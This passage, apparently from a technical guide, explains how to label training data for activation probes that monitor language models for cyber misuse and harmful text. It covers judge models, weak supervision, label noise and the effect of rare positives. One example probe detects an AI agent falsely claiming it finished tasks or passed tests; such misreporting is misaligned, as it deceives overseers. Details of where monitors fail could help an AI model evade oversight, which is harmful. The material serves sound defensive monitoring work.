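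Judges should do better on a well-defined safety property, such as whether a situation is high-stakes, than on the vaguer question of which reply is better. The agreement McKenzie and colleagues found between GPT-4o and people fits this expectation, but they had GPT-4o discard ambiguous conversations from their test sets, which probably made agreement easier.

People also disagree with each other. Two annotators of HH-RLHF give the same answer only about 63% of the time, which Galatolo and Beloucif treat as roughly the highest accuracy a labeller can reach. But a good judge could exceed it. Suppose each annotator independently gives the correct label with probability α. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

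α² + (1 − α)² = 0.63,

which gives α ≈ 0.75. A judge that was always right would match a single annotator about 75% of the time, because only the annotator would make mistakes. This is one reason GPT-4o could sometimes agree with the human raters of McKenzie and colleagues more often than the raters agreed with each other.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with a person. If they agree on 18 of 20 examples, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The developer should also count false positives and false negatives separately. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts can have the same overall agreement rate as one that misses 5% of harmful texts, but the two cause very different problems when harmful texts are rare.

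### Rules about words and outcomes

Rules take almost no computing power and always give the same example the same label. For a spam filter, *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) suggests marking an email as spam if it contains a link or a request for money, and as legitimate if the sender is in the user's contacts. Each rule performs poorly alone, since many legitimate emails contain links and a friend's hacked account can send spam.

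A rule does better if it can abstain, giving no label when it does not apply. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule for finding sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the rule outputs "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains. The rule may be accurate where it applies, but it gives no label to a sentence that uses "induced" or "led to" instead.

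Another rule looks up the chemical and disease in a medical database, so it can recognise a causal link regardless of how the sentence is worded. But it can also label a sentence "true" because the database contains the link, even if the sentence only mentions the two names together.

Individual neurons inside a language model may be more useful than word rules. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and the neuron's contribution to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. A developer could use them to find likely positives before training a first probe.

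An outcome rule checks what happened rather than how someone described it. For the probe that detects false claims of completed tasks, a program could read the log and compare the number of tests that ran with the number in the suite. If only 212 of 340 ran, a claim that the full suite passed is false.

Outcome rules mislabel some examples when the outcome is related to the property but not identical to it. For example, a wrong answer to a factual question is a lie only if the model believes something else. A rule that labels every wrong answer as a lie gives honest mistakes the same label as deception, and the probe may learn to detect ignorance. The rule for completed tasks avoids this problem because its definition of a positive does not depend on intent.

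### Labels from an earlier probe

A developer with a few hundred trusted labels can train a probe on them and use it to label much more data. Galatolo and Beloucif trained linear probes on up to 500 pairs of replies with known preferences. They then used a probe to score both replies in each of about 50,000 new pairs and labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred.

On HH-RLHF, the probes chose the correct reply 57% to 62% of the time, while judge models did no better than guessing. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, a probe on the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, was right 75% and 62% of the time, respectively, which was better than that model's own judgments but worse than those of Qwen 3 14B.

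Even labels this poor were useful in bulk. Galatolo and Beloucif used them to train language models to give preferred replies. They trained one copy of Qwen 3 14B on the probe's 50,000 labels and another on only the 500 original labels. A separate judge model favoured the replies from the copy trained on the probe's labels in 47% of cases and those from the other copy in 29%, and rated the rest as ties. The smallest of the five models did slightly worse with the probe's labels. Across the models, the advantage of the probe's labels disappeared once the other copy had between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. Labelling a few thousand examples properly would therefore have been better than using the probe to label 50,000.

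These experiments trained language models. Using the method to train another probe has an additional limitation. If both probes are linear and use the same activations, the new probe can reproduce the old one's boundary exactly. With enough data, it will become nearly a copy, including the mistakes. The labels are more useful if the new probe uses activations from a different layer or model, or if people or a judge correct some of the labels first.

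### Estimating accuracy from agreements

A developer using several weak sources has to decide what to do when they disagree. The simplest option is a majority vote, but that gives an unreliable source as much influence as a reliable one. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to estimate each source's accuracy without any true labels, using only how often the sources agree and disagree.

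Each source is a voter that outputs +1 for positive, −1 for negative or 0 for an abstention. In the basic model, half of the examples are positive. Voter i votes on a share βᵢ of the examples, and its vote is correct with probability αᵢ. If the true class is y, the probability of its output is therefore

- βᵢαᵢ for a vote equal to y
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) for the opposite vote
- 1 − βᵢ for an abstention

The basic model assumes that voters err independently given the true class, so the probability of a full set of votes is the product of these terms. Because y is unknown, the method averages that product over the two possible classes, then finds the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely. The fitted model is called a label model.

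With three voters that never abstain, we can estimate the accuracies by hand. Suppose the developer of the probe for false completion claims has a large generated set and uses a log-checking program, a judge model and the generator's instructions as voters 1, 2 and 3. Let λᵢ be the vote of voter i, and let aᵢ be the average of λᵢy. The product λᵢy is +1 for a correct vote and −1 for a wrong one, so

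aᵢ = αᵢ − (1 − αᵢ) = 2αᵢ − 1.

We cannot calculate aᵢ directly without knowing y, but we can calculate the average of λ₁λ₂. Since y² = 1, λ₁λ₂ equals (λ₁y)(λ₂y), and if the errors are independent, its average is a₁a₂. Suppose the three averages are as follows.

| Pair of voters | Share of examples on which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Log check and judge | 78% | a₁a₂ = 0.56 |
| Log check and instructions | 74% | a₁a₃ = 0.48 |
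| Judge and instructions | 71% | a₂a₃ = 0.42 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8.

Then a₂ = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and a₃ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. Since αᵢ = (1 + aᵢ)/2, the log check is 90% accurate, the judge 85% and the instructions 80%.

The values −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would give the same three products, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The developer therefore has to assume that the voters are right more often than wrong.

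### Turning votes into training labels

With balanced classes, a vote with estimated accuracy α gets a weight of ln(α / (1 − α)), which is 2.20 for the log check, 1.73 for the judge and 1.39 for the instructions. If the log check votes +1 and the other two vote −1, the total is 2.20 − 1.73 − 1.39 = −0.92. The sigmoid function turns this into a 28% probability that the example is positive.

In this case, the weighted vote always matches a majority vote, because any two voters outweigh the third. Both methods are correct 94% of the time. The weights would change the answer if one voter were much better than the others. With accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%, a majority vote would be correct only 89% of the time, so following the best voter alone would be better.

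Weights also help when a voter abstains. If the judge abstains and the log check votes +1 but the instructions vote −1, a majority vote is tied. The weighted total is 0.81, which gives a 69% probability that the example is positive, assuming the judge is equally likely to abstain on either class.

Ratner and colleagues train the final classifier on that probability, q, rather than rounding it up to 1. In the cross-entropy loss, q replaces the label y. An example with q = 0.5 then pushes the probe towards an output of 0.5, while one with q = 0.99 has almost the same effect as a label of 1.

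Ratner, Bach and colleagues built a system called Snorkel around this method. In their tests on medical text, images and other data, estimating the voters' accuracies and correlations improved final performance by 5.81% over weighting them equally. The resulting classifiers performed within an average of 3.60% of those trained on large hand-labelled sets. These classifiers took text and images as input rather than activations, so the figures may not hold for probes.

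The method replaces most hand labelling, but Ratner and colleagues assume that Snorkel's users have a small labelled set for developing their rules and another for testing the classifier. More unlabelled data makes the estimates of the voters' accuracies more precise, at about the same rate as more labelled data would in ordinary training, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about how the voters make mistakes.

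### When judges share errors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with judge models. Two judges may have learned from similar text, and both follow the same written definition. If the definition does not cover partly completed tasks, both may label them wrongly.

Suppose the judge in the earlier example is still 85% accurate, but a second language-model judge, which is 80% accurate, replaces the generator's instructions as voter 3. Because the two judges share a blind spot, they agree on 85% of examples instead of the 71% expected from independent voters. Their average product rises from 0.42 to 0.70, while the other two products stay the same. The same calculation now gives very different estimates.

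| Voter | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log check | 90% | 81% |
| First judge | 85% | 95% |
| Second judge | 80% | 89% |

The method treats agreement between the two judges as evidence that both are right, so it ranks the most accurate voter as the least accurate. If two judges were identical, it would estimate their accuracy at 100%, however many mistakes they made.

Nothing in the votes gives the problem away, because three unknown accuracies can fit three products perfectly. A fourth voter provides a partial check. It raises the number of products to six with only four unknowns, and independent errors would require

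(a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = (a₁a₃)(a₂a₄) = (a₁a₄)(a₂a₃).

If these products differ by more than chance would explain, at least some voters share errors. Ratner and colleagues' method lets users specify how voters are related, for example that one is similar to another or usually corrects its mistakes. Snorkel can also estimate such relationships from the votes.

Neither method helps with an error that every voter makes, since it produces no disagreement. Combining different types of voter is therefore better than adding more judges. A log check, a judge and a person are less likely to make the same mistake than three language models with the same prompt. A small sample labelled by people can also reveal shared errors that don't show up in agreement rates.

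### A fixed graph of policy questions

Alfano and colleagues labelled the data for their cyber-misuse probe with a more elaborate judge, a workflow that divides each long conversation into chunks and labels them separately. The conversations mix harmful steps with ordinary work, so a single label for a whole conversation would be wrong for much of its content.

A language model first reads the complete conversation and divides it into chunks, choosing from boundaries that a program proposes at the ends of paragraphs, sentences and blocks of code. The model keeps together text that serves the same purpose and starts a new chunk when the intent or behaviour changes. A harmful command and the reasoning that leads to it can belong to the same chunk. If only the command were labelled harmful, training would penalise a probe for detecting harm during the reasoning, when there is still time to intervene.

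To label a chunk, the judge works through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy. It sees the conversation only up to that chunk, so the label cannot depend on later events. Each answer leads to another question or to a final label. If the judge is uncertain, it either answers more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every path the judge follows ends in the same one.

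As an invented example, suppose a user asks for a network scan and the judge cannot determine whether this is an offensive technique, so it follows both branches. "No" leads directly to "harmless", and "yes" leads to a question about whether the user owns the network. If the conversation shows that the user does, both branches end in "harmless" and the chunk gets that label, even though the first question remains unanswered. If ownership is unclear, the branches could end differently, so the chunk gets no label.

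Unlabelled chunks add nothing directly to the training loss, but the probe still reads them as context for later chunks. McKenzie and colleagues used a stricter filter, which removed doubtful examples altogether. In the test data, the workflow left only 99 of about 117,000 request and assistance chunks unlabelled, or less than 0.1%. Follow-up questions may have resolved most of the uncertainty, or the judge may have been too confident about borderline cases.

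There is some evidence that the judge missed harmful content. At the looser of its two thresholds, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, compared with 0.8% in completely harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful. They did not count how many, and some flags may have occurred because the probe was slow to lower its score after a harmful passage. Even so, a person checking for doubtful labels can save time by starting with the examples on which the probe and the judge disagree most.

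### Labelling chunks or whole conversations

Labelling chunks takes many more decisions than labelling conversations, but it prevents many errors. About 46% of the training conversations contained harm, but only 22% of the chunks were harmful. If harmful and harmless conversations had the same average number of chunks, copying each harmful conversation's label to all its chunks would mislabel about half of those chunks.

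Alfano and colleagues tested the value of the finer labels by training pairs of probes that differed only in whether they learned from chunks or from whole conversations ("traces"). A trace was positive if any of its chunks was harmful. The scores use their rescaled measure for false positive rates up to 10%.

| What the probe had to detect | Trained on chunk labels | Trained on trace labels |
|---|---|---|
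| Harmful request chunks | 0.900 | 0.641 |
| Harmful assistance chunks | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| Traces containing harm | 0.947 | 0.958 |

The probes trained on chunks were far better at locating harm, while those trained on traces were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any. The table shows results for one learning rate, and the other two gave the same pattern.

The training loss helps explain this. Neither kind of label specifies which token is harmful, so the loss gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. With the setting used in this comparison, if the three tokens in a chunk score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 96% of the weight. A probe trained on traces can therefore get a low loss on a harmful conversation by giving a high score to a few tokens anywhere in it, and training does little to lower its score during a refusal in the same conversation. With chunk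 labels, the loss directly penalises high scores during the refusal.

The best unit to label depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system sends the whole conversation to a reviewer, trace labels may be good enough. If it has to interrupt a harmful action and let harmless work continue, it needs labels for smaller parts of the conversation. According to Alfano and colleagues, the Anthropic and OpenAI probes they reviewed use one label per turn, while Google's Gemini probes use one per conversation.

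### Why positive labels are often wrong for rare events

Even if a judge works well on generated examples, most of its positive labels can be wrong when it searches real traffic, where positives may be rare. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are positive, and the judge finds 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it would correctly label 900 as positive and wrongly label 9,990 as positive, so about 8% of its positive labels would be correct.

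| | Actually positive | Actually negative | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Labelled negative | 100 | 989,010 | 99.99% |

More generally, if π is the share of conversations that are positive, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate, the share of its positive labels that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a generated set where half the examples are positive, the same judge's positive labels would be 98.9% correct. It would need a false positive rate a hundred times lower, about 0.01%, to reach even 90% on the real traffic. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy only on a balanced set could easily overlook this.

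Checking the flagged conversations again can remove most of the false positives. If a second judge has the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent, it will keep 810 of the 900 true positives and about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 89% of the remaining positive labels will be correct. If it repeats half of the first judge's false positives, only 14% will be correct. The check should therefore use a person, an outcome rule or a different kind of judge.

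This kind of filtering also makes human review practical. Reviewers would need to read about 1,200 flagged conversations to find 100 true positives, compared with 100,000 chosen at random. An early probe can do the initial filtering with even less computation than a judge. A related OpenAI tool, LASER, combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to choose useful data for safety evaluations.

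Data programming needs similar care when positives are rare. Suppose three voters each flag a random 1% of conversations, regardless of whether the property is present. Any two still agree about 98% of the time, because both usually vote negative. The three-voter calculation would estimate that each is 99% accurate, even though each finds only 1% of the positives. It is safer to fit the label model on a set in which positives are common, such as generated examples or conversations selected by an earlier filter.

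The negative labels are almost all correct, so a developer can train on them with little checking. The 100 missed positives are hard to find among nearly a million negatives. A person who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would expect to find only one. A different kind of filter, run over the same traffic, is more likely to find them, especially if the judge's definition left out the kind of conversation they belong to.

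## How wrong labels affect a probe

Two training sets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different probes. Random errors, which depend on nothing in a text except its true class, largely cancel out, so a larger training set can make up for them. Systematic errors follow some other feature of the text, such as a word, a topic or a style. A probe can learn that feature, and more data labelled the same way will only reinforce the mistake.

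### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose that a share a of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors are random, the labelled positives have an average activation of (1 − a)μ₊ + aμ₋, and the labelled negatives have an average of (1 − b)μ₋ + bμ₊. The difference between the two is

(1 − a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋).

Random errors therefore make the difference of means shorter without changing its direction. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the class means were (4, 3) and (1, 1), which gave θ = (3, 2). If a quarter of the examples in each labelled class are mislabelled, the means become (3.25, 2.5) and (1.75, 1.5). Their difference is (1.5, 1), half of θ, so it ranks texts in the same order as θ.

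That calculation uses exact averages, but averages from a real training set have sampling error. Wrong labels multiply the signal by 1 − a − b without reducing this error to match. The error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so restoring the original ratio of signal to error takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as much data.

| Wrong labels in each class | Signal left, 1 − a − b | Data needed for the same precision |
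|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 13% | 0.74 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a matching result for classifiers trained to rank positives above negatives. With random errors, the expected ranking loss is (1 − a − b) times the loss on correct labels, plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. The result requires a symmetric loss, meaning the penalties for scores of z and −z always add up to the same number. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives an error bound for the same setting, which grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b). If the bound falls with the square root of the number of examples, it implies the same data requirement as the table.

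Wrong labels do much more harm when positives are rare, because most of the labelled positives may then be wrong. The judge in the earlier example searched a million conversations and labelled 10,890 as positive, only 900 of them correctly, so a is about 0.92 and 1 − a − b is about 0.083. Even if the errors were random, those 10,890 labels would locate the probe's direction only as precisely as 74 correctly labelled positives. Checking them all and keeping only the 900 true positives would make the set about 12 times as informative.

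### Rankings survive but thresholds move

Class probabilities shrink in a similar way. Let p be the probability that a text is positive, r the share of positives that the labeller finds, and f the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The probability that the text gets a positive label is

q = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p.

As long as r is greater than f, q rises whenever p does. A probe that learned q perfectly would therefore rank texts in the same order as one that learned p, so on correctly labelled data it would have the same AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate.

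The scores themselves change, however. If the labeller finds 70% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives, they fall into a narrower range.

| True probability, p | Probability of a positive label, q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would now miss every text with p below 0.69, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would never raise an alarm. If the labeller makes errors at the same rate in both classes, a threshold of 0.5 stays correct, but every other threshold shifts. With 13% errors in each class, a text with p = 0.9 gets a score of about 0.80.

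A developer who knows r and f can recover the true probability as p = (q − f)/(r − f). Setting the threshold by its false positive rate on held-out negatives, as with class weighting, is simpler because it works for any r and f.

### When random errors do more damage

These results assume that the probe can represent q, which a logistic probe generally cannot, because its output approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes while q levels off at f and r. In theory, this mismatch can make the probe useless. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that, on some data sets a linear classifier could separate perfectly, logistic regression does no better than guessing after even a small share of the labels is randomly flipped.

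This happens because logistic loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a probe's score for a positive text rises from 1 to 10. If the label is correct, the loss falls by only 0.31. If the label is wrong, the loss rises by 8.69. A few mislabelled texts far from the boundary can therefore outweigh many correctly labelled ones and pull the boundary towards the mislabelled texts.

The difference of means avoids this problem. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that it minimises a loss that falls linearly as the score improves, so the gain from a correct label balances the penalty for a wrong one. They also show that strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes logistic regression behave almost the same way, because small weights keep all the scores near zero, where the logistic loss is nearly linear. Long and Servedio built their data set to cause this failure,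 and the experiments below suggest that wrong labels do less harm with ordinary activations.

Overfitting is a more common problem, because a linear probe can usually fit a few hundred labels perfectly, including wrong ones. If 40 of them are wrong, a probe with a perfect training score has learned all 40 mistakes. It fits them using features that happen to distinguish those texts, which adds error to its scores for new texts. The formula for the difference of means does not include this error, so an overfitted probe may need more data than the table suggests.

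### An experiment on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest test of random label errors in probe training. The paper examines whether features from sparse autoencoders help probes cope with difficult training data. It uses 113 classification tasks, including detecting spam, identifying a historical figure's occupation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The probes read the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

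To test the effect of label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and left the test labels unchanged. They compared logistic regression on the activations with logistic regression on the 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the classes. They had expected the features to help, because a small set of meaningful features should be harder to fit to wrong labels.

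The autoencoder probes did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression at any noise level. The appendix shows that they beat it on some data sets at every noise level, but that they performed worse as the noise increased. They also had no average benefit on Llama-3.1-8B. Regularised logistic regression is therefore a reasonable default when label errors are random.

The formula suggests why probes can still work when many labels are flipped. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their standard probes on up to 1,024 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, 1,024 examples are about as useful as 164 correctly labeled ones, and with 40% flipped, about as useful as 41. Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations needed only 22 examples to reach half of their eventual gain, so a probe for a property that easy might still work fairly well with 40% of the labels flipped. A probe for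 instruction-following, which needs 164 examples to reach half of its gain, would not work as well at that rate.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the opposite result. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, built probes to find personal information in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It trained the probes on synthetic text and changed between 1% and 50% of the labels on tokens that contained personal information. Autoencoder probes were generally less affected by the wrong labels than activation probes.

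The two tests differ in several ways. In Goodfire's test, most of the probes were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they classified single tokens. The wrong labels also only confused one type of personal information with another. A name might be labeled as an address, for example, but the labels still separated personal information from ordinary text, which is the distinction that matters most to a privacy filter. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports a smaller check, in which flipping 5% to 15% of a linear probe's labels slightly lowered the correlation between the probe and autoencoder features.

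All three experiments chose the wrong labels at random. They show little about what happens when a judge model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Systematic errors teach the probe a rule

Suppose a training set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and a certain word occurs in 10% of each, so the word is uncorrelated with the property. If the judge labels every negative that contains the word as positive, it produces 100 wrong labels. The table compares this with flipping the labels of 100 randomly chosen negatives.

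| Labels | Labelled positives with the word | Labelled negatives with the word |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| 100 random negatives flipped | 110 of 1,100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All negatives with the word flipped | 200 of 1,100 (18%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |

Each set of errors affects 5% of the labels. After the random flips, the word is equally common in both classes, so it doesn't help the probe predict the labels. After the judge's errors, every text with the word has a positive label, so the probe can reduce its loss by treating the word as a sign of the property. Using 100 times as much data would leave these percentages unchanged. It would reduce the harm from the random errors but reinforce the probe's association between the word and the property.

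A probe that learned the judge's labels perfectly would give the same high score to all true positives and to the 10% of negatives with the word. Its AUROC on correct labels would be high, at 0.95, but a threshold that catches the positives would also flag 10% of harmless traffic. Because the flagged texts all have the same score, the developer could only reach a 1% false positive rate by discarding nine-tenths of them at random, which would reduce recall to 10%.

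Realistic errors of this kind often depend on the meaning of the text rather than a single word. For example, a judge that labels the request instead of the reply, as happened in one of Checkervarty's test sets, will call polite refusals harmful whenever the request is alarming. A probe trained on those labels may detect alarming requests well but harmful replies poorly.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies which errors of this kind do lasting damage, letting r and f in the formula for q vary from text to text. If a text's label is equally likely to be wrong whichever class the text belongs to, and that chance is always below 50%, the best classifier with a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. This holds even if some texts are much harder to label than others.

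Wrong labels can change the ranking of texts even when every text stays on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose one text has p = 0.9 and a 40% chance of a wrong label, while another has p = 0.7 and always gets the correct label. For the first text, q = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so it ranks below the second, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.65 would flag only the second. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if errors are most common on borderline texts and become rarer as texts become clearer, with an extra condition on how the error rates of the two classes differ. Errors by tired or hurried human labellers might fit this pattern, but a judge's errors don't if it misreads clear refusals.

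These proofs assume a flexible classifier and unlimited data. They also assume that every text is more likely to be labeled positive if it is truly positive than if it is truly negative. The judge in the word example breaks this assumption because it labels every text containing the word as positive.

### Errors made by language models

In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared language models' labeling errors with artificial errors. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on SemEval, a data set for classifying how two things in a sentence are related, with nine classes and 1,749 training examples.

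| Source of the training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips to any other class | 50% | 65% |
| Flips that depend on features of the text | 50% | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | 48% | 52% |
| Flips to one similar class | 50% | 41% |
| Vote of 164 rules written by experts | 83% | 84% |

The four sources with an error rate of about 50% led to accuracies from 41% to 65%, so the error rate alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. Random flips reduced accuracy the least because they spread the errors over eight wrong classes. The correct class kept about half of the labels, while each wrong class got about 6%. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, the wrong class got about as many labels as the correct one.

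Llama-3-70B's labels did more harm than randomly flipped labels. Ye and colleagues found that the model's accuracy varied from class to class and its mistakes reflected real relationships between classes. Other language models made similar mistakes.

A probe for a single safety property has only two classes, so every wrong label names the opposite class. If half the labels were flipped at random, they would carry no information about the property. The SemEval figures therefore show how much the pattern of errors matters, but not how many errors a probe can tolerate. Training also changed BERT's weights, so BERT could fit the errors more easily than a linear probe could.

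### Whether a probe can beat its labeller

A probe can be more accurate than the judge that labelled its training data, because it learns what many labels have in common. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of texts, 6% through random errors and 4% through systematic ones. With enough data, a good probe would average out the random errors and copy the systematic ones. It would then be right on 96% of texts, compared with 90% for the judge.

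Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made this idea well known in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models consistently did better than the models that had labelled their data. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when it was trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident answers. A probe could benefit in a similar way if the probed model already represents the property well and the weak labels only have to indicate which direction in its activations to read.

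More recent results are mixed. Ye and colleagues report 15 comparisons between an ordinary BERT classifier and the language model that labelled its data. The classifier was more accurate in ten, but nine of those were on SemEval, where only 41% to 58% of the labels were correct. On the other three tasks, 74% to 96% of the labels were correct, and the classifier was more accurate in only one of five comparisons, by 0.6 percentage points. When the labels are good, a classifier has fewer random errors to average out, and its own mistakes can cancel the gain.

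Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Some of its original labels look wrong. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labelled "grammatical". For 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the original label 25% of the time.

The team trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the vote. A logistic regression probe was about as accurate as its training labels. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, a classifier using one autoencoder feature did best, and logistic regression did much worse than an autoencoder probe with 128 features.

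A classifier with a single feature can learn little of a labeller's habits, but it also misses useful information. It was no more accurate than the others overall, and it must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels matched the vote. The language models' vote may be wrong on some sentences. In an earlier check, native speakers' majority verdicts disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

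Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe is a more encouraging case. It seems to have caught some harmful chunks that its judge missed, although this does not show that the probe was more accurate overall.

Whether a probe copies a particular error depends largely on how consistently the judge makes it. If the judge mislabels 20% of the harmless texts that contain a certain word, an ideal probe gives those texts a score of about 0.2, well below a clear positive. At 60% their scores cross a threshold of 0.5, and at 100% they score the same as true positives. The probe must also be able to detect whatever triggers the error. Activations contain plenty of information about words, topics and styles, so a probe can probably learn most of a judge's systematic errors. A larger or less regularised probe can learn narrower errors, and more training data gives it more examples of them.

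The risk may be greatest when the probed model is also the judge, because its activations may represent the same misunderstanding that produced the wrong label. Correct labels from another source can counteract the error, but only if they cover the kinds of text that the judge mislabels.

### Remedies for random errors

The simplest remedy is to label more texts. A developer could instead ask the judge to label each text three times and take the majority vote. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. The developer then needs 1.6 times as many texts as with perfect labels and, at three calls per text, 4.8 times as many calls as there are texts in the perfectly labelled set. Labelling each text once requires 2.8 times as many texts but only 2.8 times as many calls, so it is the better choice unless texts are scarce.

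Regularisation limits how much the probe can change to fit individual mislabelled examples. A developer can try several strengths and compare them on held-out data, but errors in the held-out labels make the differences harder to see. A difference-of-means probe is a useful check because it cannot memorise single examples. If it does better than logistic regression on new texts, the logistic probe is probably overfitting.

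Loss correction builds the labeller's error rates into the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions. In the forward version, the probe outputs p, and the loss compares the label with q = f + (r − f)p, the probability that the labeller marks the text positive, where r is the labeller's true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. This lets p estimate the probability that the text is truly positive. It also prevents a few wrong labels from dominating the loss. If f is 0.05, a text labelled positive can add at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss, even as p approaches 0, whereas ordinary logistic loss has no upper limit.

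The backward version changes the loss so that its average over the random errors equals the loss on correct labels. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the usual losses for a positive and a negative label, a text labelled positive contributes

[(1 − f)ℓ₁ − (1 − r)ℓ₀] / (r − f).

This can be negative, and dividing by r − f magnifies random variation when the labels are poor. The forward version did better in Patrini and colleagues' tests on images and film reviews.

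Both versions need values for r and f. A developer can estimate them by relabelling a random sample by hand. Patrini and colleagues estimate them without any correct labels, by assuming that each class has some unmistakable examples. If a probe trained on the uncorrected labels gives the clearest positives a score of about 0.7, then r is about 0.7. In their experiments, errors in these estimates were the main obstacle to near-perfect results. Correction may bring little benefit to a monitor that sets its threshold by a false positive rate, because random label errors don't change the ideal ranking of examples.

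*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that tries to find wrongly labelled examples and remove them. The method first uses cross-validation, so that each example gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it. For each class, it then takes the examples with that label and averages their predicted probability of belonging to the class. Suppose the average for the negative class is 0.9. If a text labelled positive has a 0.94 probability of being negative, it exceeds that average, and the method counts its label as a likely mistake. A text labelled positive with a 0.7 probability of being negative stays in the training set. After removing the likely mistakes, the developer trains again and gives more weight to classes that lost many examples.

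The method beat seven others on CIFAR, a set of small images. It also found ambiguous categories in ImageNet, a larger image collection, where Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". The main danger for probes is that an unusual but correct example can look like a mistake. If only five of the positives are of a rare kind, a probe trained mostly on the other kinds may classify all five as negative, and pruning would remove the only examples from which it could learn to recognize that kind. A person should check the suspected mistakes before deleting them, at least when positives are scarce.

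### Remedies for systematic errors

Neither loss correction nor confident learning fixes the word example. Loss correction assumes that a text's chance of a wrong label depends only on its true class. It can account for 10% of the negatives having the wrong label, but not for all of them containing the same word. Confident learning fails because every classifier in the cross-validation learns the same rule and predicts that a harmless text with the word is positive. This prediction matches the wrong label, so the text isn't flagged. Regularisation may weaken the rule but will also weaken the real signal.

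Dropping ambiguous cases helps if the judge's errors are concentrated among them. Suppose 20% of the texts are ambiguous, and the judge mislabels 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Removing the ambiguous texts lowers the overall error rate from 7.6% to 2% but also removes a fifth of the data. If the errors are random, the data formula gives almost the same precision either way. Dropping these texts is therefore most useful when the judge tends to get them wrong in the same direction. It doesn't remove errors that the judge makes confidently.

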